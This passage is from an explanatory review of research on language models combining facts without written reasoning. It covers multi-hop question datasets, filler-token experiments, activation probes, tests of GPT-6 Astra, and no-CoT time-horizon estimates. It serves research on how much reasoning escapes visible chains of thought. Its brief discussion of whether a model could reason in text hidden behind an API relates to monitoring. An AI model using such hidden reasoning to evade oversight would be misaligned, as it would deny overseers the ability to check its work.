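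Experiments without fine-tuned facts support this account. Karmim and colleagues put all their invented biographies into pretraining. Their networks couldn't combine facts about people who had appeared only in single facts, although they answered up to 97% of the single-fact questions about them. Even for people who had appeared in combined facts, accuracy depended on the wording. It was about 2% with sentences that named the bridge entity, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", and 54% when "Delia Crane" was left out. These networks were small, though, and a large model trained on varied text may need less training on combined facts.

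Too little practice could also explain the failure on couples and birth cities. Each practice chain contributed one two-hop fact and two single facts, a ratio of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks did not begin to answer even II questions until the ratio exceeded about 5.4. Nobody knows the ratio in the text used to pretrain large models, or whether the same threshold applies to them.

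To separate the two explanations, researchers could fine-tune a model on Hay's birthplace and also train it on two-hop questions that reach Hay through other people, such as a neighbor or a colleague. If the model could then output the birthplace of Russ's spouse, a lack of training on such questions would explain the original failure. If it still failed after plenty of this training, the objection that fine-tuning stores facts differently would be much stronger.

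## Multi-hop questions that are hard to guess

Models may store invented facts differently from natural ones, and the filters in SOCRATES leave mostly obscure subjects. Another option is to join unrelated, well-known facts through a number, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Both facts are common in training text, but hardly anyone has a reason to write about Tesla and radon together.

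### Four limits on guessing

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, built a dataset of such questions for *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent (No-CoT) Reasoning* (2026). "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

First, each hop must have many possible answers. For example, there are 118 elements, and famous people have died at almost every adult age.

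The best single guess must also be right less than 5% of the time at every hop. If the limit applied only to the final answer, a model could still guess the first hop. Suppose most people in the dataset had died at 86, and the questions then asked for dozens of different things, such as the element with that atomic number or the best picture at the Oscars ceremony with that number. No final answer would be common, but a model that couldn't work out anyone's age at death could assume 86 and get most of the questions right. With the limit on both hops, a model that can do only one of them has to guess the other, and a fixed guess will fail more than 95% of the time.

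The chains contain no loops. If a question went from an element to its atomic number and back to the element, a model could skip both steps and still answer correctly.

Finally, no phrase in a question may name the bridge entity outright. "The first president of the United States" is practically another name for George Washington, so a question that uses it has one fewer hop than it seems to.

The 5% limit covers guesses that ignore the subject, but not guesses based on partial knowledge. A model that has worked out only that Tesla died in his eighties can pick one of ten ages. If it then finds the right element for that age, it will be correct about 10% of the time.

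### Scores on two and three hops

A wrong answer shows a failure to combine facts only if the model knows each fact and the question makes sense. Greenblatt tested both conditions and found 99.7% accuracy on single hops and 96.8% on the full questions with written reasoning. Missing facts and confusing wording can therefore explain only a few of the errors.

Without written reasoning, GPT-4 (2023) got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right. Always guessing the same answer could match the three-hop score, and guessing from a rough idea of the person's age could match the two-hop score. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60% and 34%. Correcting these scores for a 5% guessing rate leaves about 58% and 31%, so most of Gemini's correct answers weren't lucky guesses.

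A year is also a number, and GPT-4o combined the facts for fewer than 6% of the SOCRATES questions that use a year as the bridge. The datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but Gemini's results make it unlikely that numbers are unusable as bridges.

Greenblatt also tested the models on more familiar facts. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% for Claude Opus 4 but fell from 60% to 53% for Gemini 3 Pro. If unfamiliar facts were the main obstacle for both models, both should have improved. The result for Opus 4 is consistent with the concern that a model can know a fact but recall it too slowly to use it within a longer question. For Gemini, something else about the new questions must have outweighed any benefit from familiarity. Gemini's lead also shrank from 29 points to one, so a ranking based on either set alone would be unreliable.

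The dataset's main weakness is its small number of templates. A few second steps, such as going from an atomic number to an element, recur in many questions, and a model that is good at them will score well. Because the bridge is always a number, the results are also weak evidence about questions that go through a person or a company.

### What filler tokens add

Greenblatt found that adding a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer raised Gemini's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34% (cited in Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026, *Reading Between the Dots*). The numbers served as filler tokens, which are tokens without useful content, such as dots. Researchers who tried filler on commercial models in 2023 had found no benefit.

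Filler can't extend the longest possible chain of computation, because an activation at layer 20 depends only on activations from lower layers, however many dots come before it. But filler does let the model do more in parallel. The model might retry a lookup that failed at an earlier token, or it might look up the elements for several likely ages at once and choose one later. The second strategy would produce correct answers without quite following the chain in the question, and Greenblatt's accuracy figures can't be used to distinguish the two strategies.

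Brauer and colleagues found that two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, also benefit from filler. This matters for probing because researchers can read these models' activations but not Gemini's. Dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help.

### Chained facts and added facts

Some tests that look like multi-hop questions ask the model to add two facts.

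| | Added facts | Chained facts |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Mozart's age at death plus the atomic number of carbon | The element whose atomic number is Mozart's age at death |
| Lookups | Mozart → 35 and carbon → 6 | Mozart → 35 → bromine |
| Can both lookups happen at once? | Yes | No |
| Answer | 41 | Bromine |

A model can retrieve 35 and 6 in parallel and then add them, because neither lookup depends on the other. With chained facts, the model can't look up the element until it has found the age. Success at adding facts therefore doesn't show that a model can chain them.

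Brauer and colleagues traced this for sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Using the logit lens, they found the first number at the early filler tokens, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. In most cases where DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

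They also tested whether the model uses these numbers. They took pairs of questions that differed in one of the two facts and copied into one question what the attention layers had stored at the other's filler tokens. For the first fact, this moved the other question's answer from about 88th to 18th place in the model's ranking. Copying only the 12 positions where the number was readable produced 93% of that shift, while copying the other 41 did little. The two numbers are therefore stored in different places, and a researcher can swap one without changing the other.

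DeepSeek V3 scored 61% on two-hop questions about letters but only 21% on sums, both without filler, so chained facts are not always harder. The letter questions do require chaining. One asks for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, so the model needs the city before it can find the letter. But there are only 26 letters, and some end names much more often than others, so guessing probably succeeds more often here than Greenblatt's rules would allow.

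With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy on these questions rose to 70%, and Kimi K2's rose from 69% to 75%. In about two thirds of DeepSeek's correct answers, the name of the bridge (a city or a chemical element) was among the two highest-ranked word tokens at the filler positions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the top 50 tokens, named the bridge in over 90% of cases. That figure is less informative because Claude could work out the name from related words on the list.

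The main copying experiments covered sums and equations, not the letter questions. The equations form a chain, as in "If ab=51; da=2ab-21; ... what is 3da-79?", where the model has to compute one variable before the next. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% with filler, and the intermediate values appeared in the expected order from lower to higher layers. Copying the filler activations from another problem moved that problem's answer from about 236th to 15th place, though the model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases. These results are good evidence for a chain inside the network, but the prompt supplies all the starting values, so the model doesn't have to recall any facts.

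### Removing hops from a question

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to handle longer chains of natural facts. That month, Subramani compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 handwritten prompts. Both models were instructed to give the answer as their first token. Each model gave 540 answers, at least 20 per prompt, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

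The most useful prompts are four versions of one question. The longest version starts with the city where Albert Einstein was born, then goes to the longest river through that city, and then to the national capital farthest downstream on that river. That capital's airport is named after an inventor, and the answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each shorter version supplies the answer to one more of the early steps.

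| The question starts from | Steps left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Removing hops is a helpful control because the end of the question stays the same. If Astra had just associated the words "inventor", "airport" and "element" with the right answer, it should have done about equally well on all four versions. But replacing "the birth city of Albert Einstein" with "Ulm" tripled its accuracy. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference between 62% and 70% easily could be.

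However, the control doesn't rule out shortcuts. Few national capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model might find the right one from that phrase alone, without using the river. The extra clauses could then lower accuracy by distracting the model, even if it never worked through them. Researchers could test for this by replacing the removed steps with irrelevant text of the same length. A better test would change the starting point so that the correct answer changes, then check whether the model's answer changes with it.

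The question would also break Greenblatt's 5% rule. Most surnames have four to ten letters, so a random choice among the roughly seven likely elements would be right about one time in seven. Astra got the longest version right 4 times out of 20, which is little evidence of a six-step chain. The 62% and 70% are much harder to explain by guessing, unless its most common guess happened to be the right element.

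Another prompt asks for the surname of a very famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain in sake, and gives no other clue. Astra scored 100% and Sol 0%. When Subramani added a step by describing Japan through its flag and the grain through the national drink, Astra still scored 100% and Sol 5%. But there aren't many very famous physicists, and a model that always guessed the same one could also score 100% on both versions.

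Asking the same question twenty times doesn't solve this problem, because it only measures how consistently a model answers, and a wrong method can produce consistent answers. The 540 answers cover only 24 prompts, several of which are variants of each other. Subramani describes the test as unsystematic and suggests that someone else add error bars and more models. Subramani had just made up many of the prompts, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training, which is an advantage over an established benchmark. Subramani left the answers out of the forum post to keep them out of future training data.

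Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when at least one fact is somewhat rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Subramani notes that the labels in the published chart may be off by one.

### What could happen behind the API

Outsiders can reach Astra only through OpenAI's API, and a model could in principle reason in text that the API doesn't show. The API reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer, but that number comes from OpenAI. Astra's mistakes are stronger evidence that it didn't reason in hidden text. The longest version of the Danube question should be easy for a strong model that can take notes, yet Astra failed it 16 times out of 20. Both models also failed all 20 attempts at a cipher puzzle.

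The Information, a technology news site, reported before the release that Astra is a looped transformer, which might explain how its network performs the extra steps. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, considers the report highly likely to be right but notes that OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

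Subramani suspects that looping helps a lot even within that limit, because the model can retrieve facts stored in its early layers several times. This fits the results from small looped networks, which learned to use facts as second steps without being trained to use those facts that way. It also fits *Beyond Parameters* (2025), which, according to Raschka, found that looping barely changed how much a network could memorize but improved its multi-step mathematics. Raschka still credits most of Astra's success to better training methods and data. Nobody outside OpenAI can look for the Danube or Belgrade in Astra's activations, so the only evidence for step-by-step retrieval comes from its answers.

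### Time horizons without written reasoning

A broader measure of what models can do without writing anything down is the 50% time horizon. It is the time that people typically need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. In 2026, Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, applied it to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. They used 43 benchmarks and prevented the models from reasoning in writing before they answered. For each model, they fitted a curve of the form

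P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a log t + b)),

where t is the time a person needs, and a is negative because longer tasks are harder. The horizon is the time at which the curve passes 50%:

t₅₀ = e^(−b/a).

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days.

If a model has memorized the answer to a question that takes people ten minutes, the method counts this as ten minutes of reasoning. Ward and colleagues concede that their suite includes some factual recall, but argue that it also contains many questions that depend heavily on reasoning, so the horizon tracks reasoning "well, but imperfectly". This is plausible, but it is a judgment about the mix of questions and leaves unknown how much of the three minutes comes from memory. They also don't release their datasets publicly, which reduces the risk that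 later models will train on them.

The human times are also uncertain because Claude Opus 4.7 estimated them for many benchmarks. Using only measured times gives nearly the same doubling time, 349 days, but the interval widens to between 166 and 1,883 days. In the forum discussion of *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one commenter pointed out that the main analysis seemed to include only one task that takes people more than half an hour. The team replied that leaving out any single benchmark doesn't materially change the trend.

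This dependence on the choice of tasks was much more visible with Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) reports results on 37 benchmarks from the suite. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5, so the fitted curve hardly fell with task length. The table uses the 31 benchmarks that require only a short answer and shows how much the estimate varied with which ones were included.

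| Benchmarks included | Astra's estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 | 2.5 hours |
| All 31, plus ten imaginary ones lasting 2 to 96 hours, each with an assumed score of zero | 19 minutes |
| Only those where scores varied enough between questions | 9 minutes |

Astra's answers were the same in every row. The post's best estimate of the horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, within a range of 8 minutes to an hour. One commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on longer tasks, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

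GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100% on the suite's n-hop lookup task, with chains of up to ten hops. The name suggests that the prompt supplies the links. If so, Astra's perfect score is little evidence that it can combine facts from memory, since the models in *ImplicitHop* also did far better when the facts were in the prompt.

A long time horizon doesn't translate into a large number of hops. Subramani estimates that, excluding the puzzles, someone who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the multi-hop questions that Astra gets wrong. That is far below the post's range of 8 minutes to an hour, but not far below its median of two to three minutes across the 16 benchmarks that each allow a usable estimate. One likely reason the horizon can be much longer on some tasks is that a network can largely work in parallel on a problem that might take a person half an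 hour, whereas the lookups in a chain have to happen in order.
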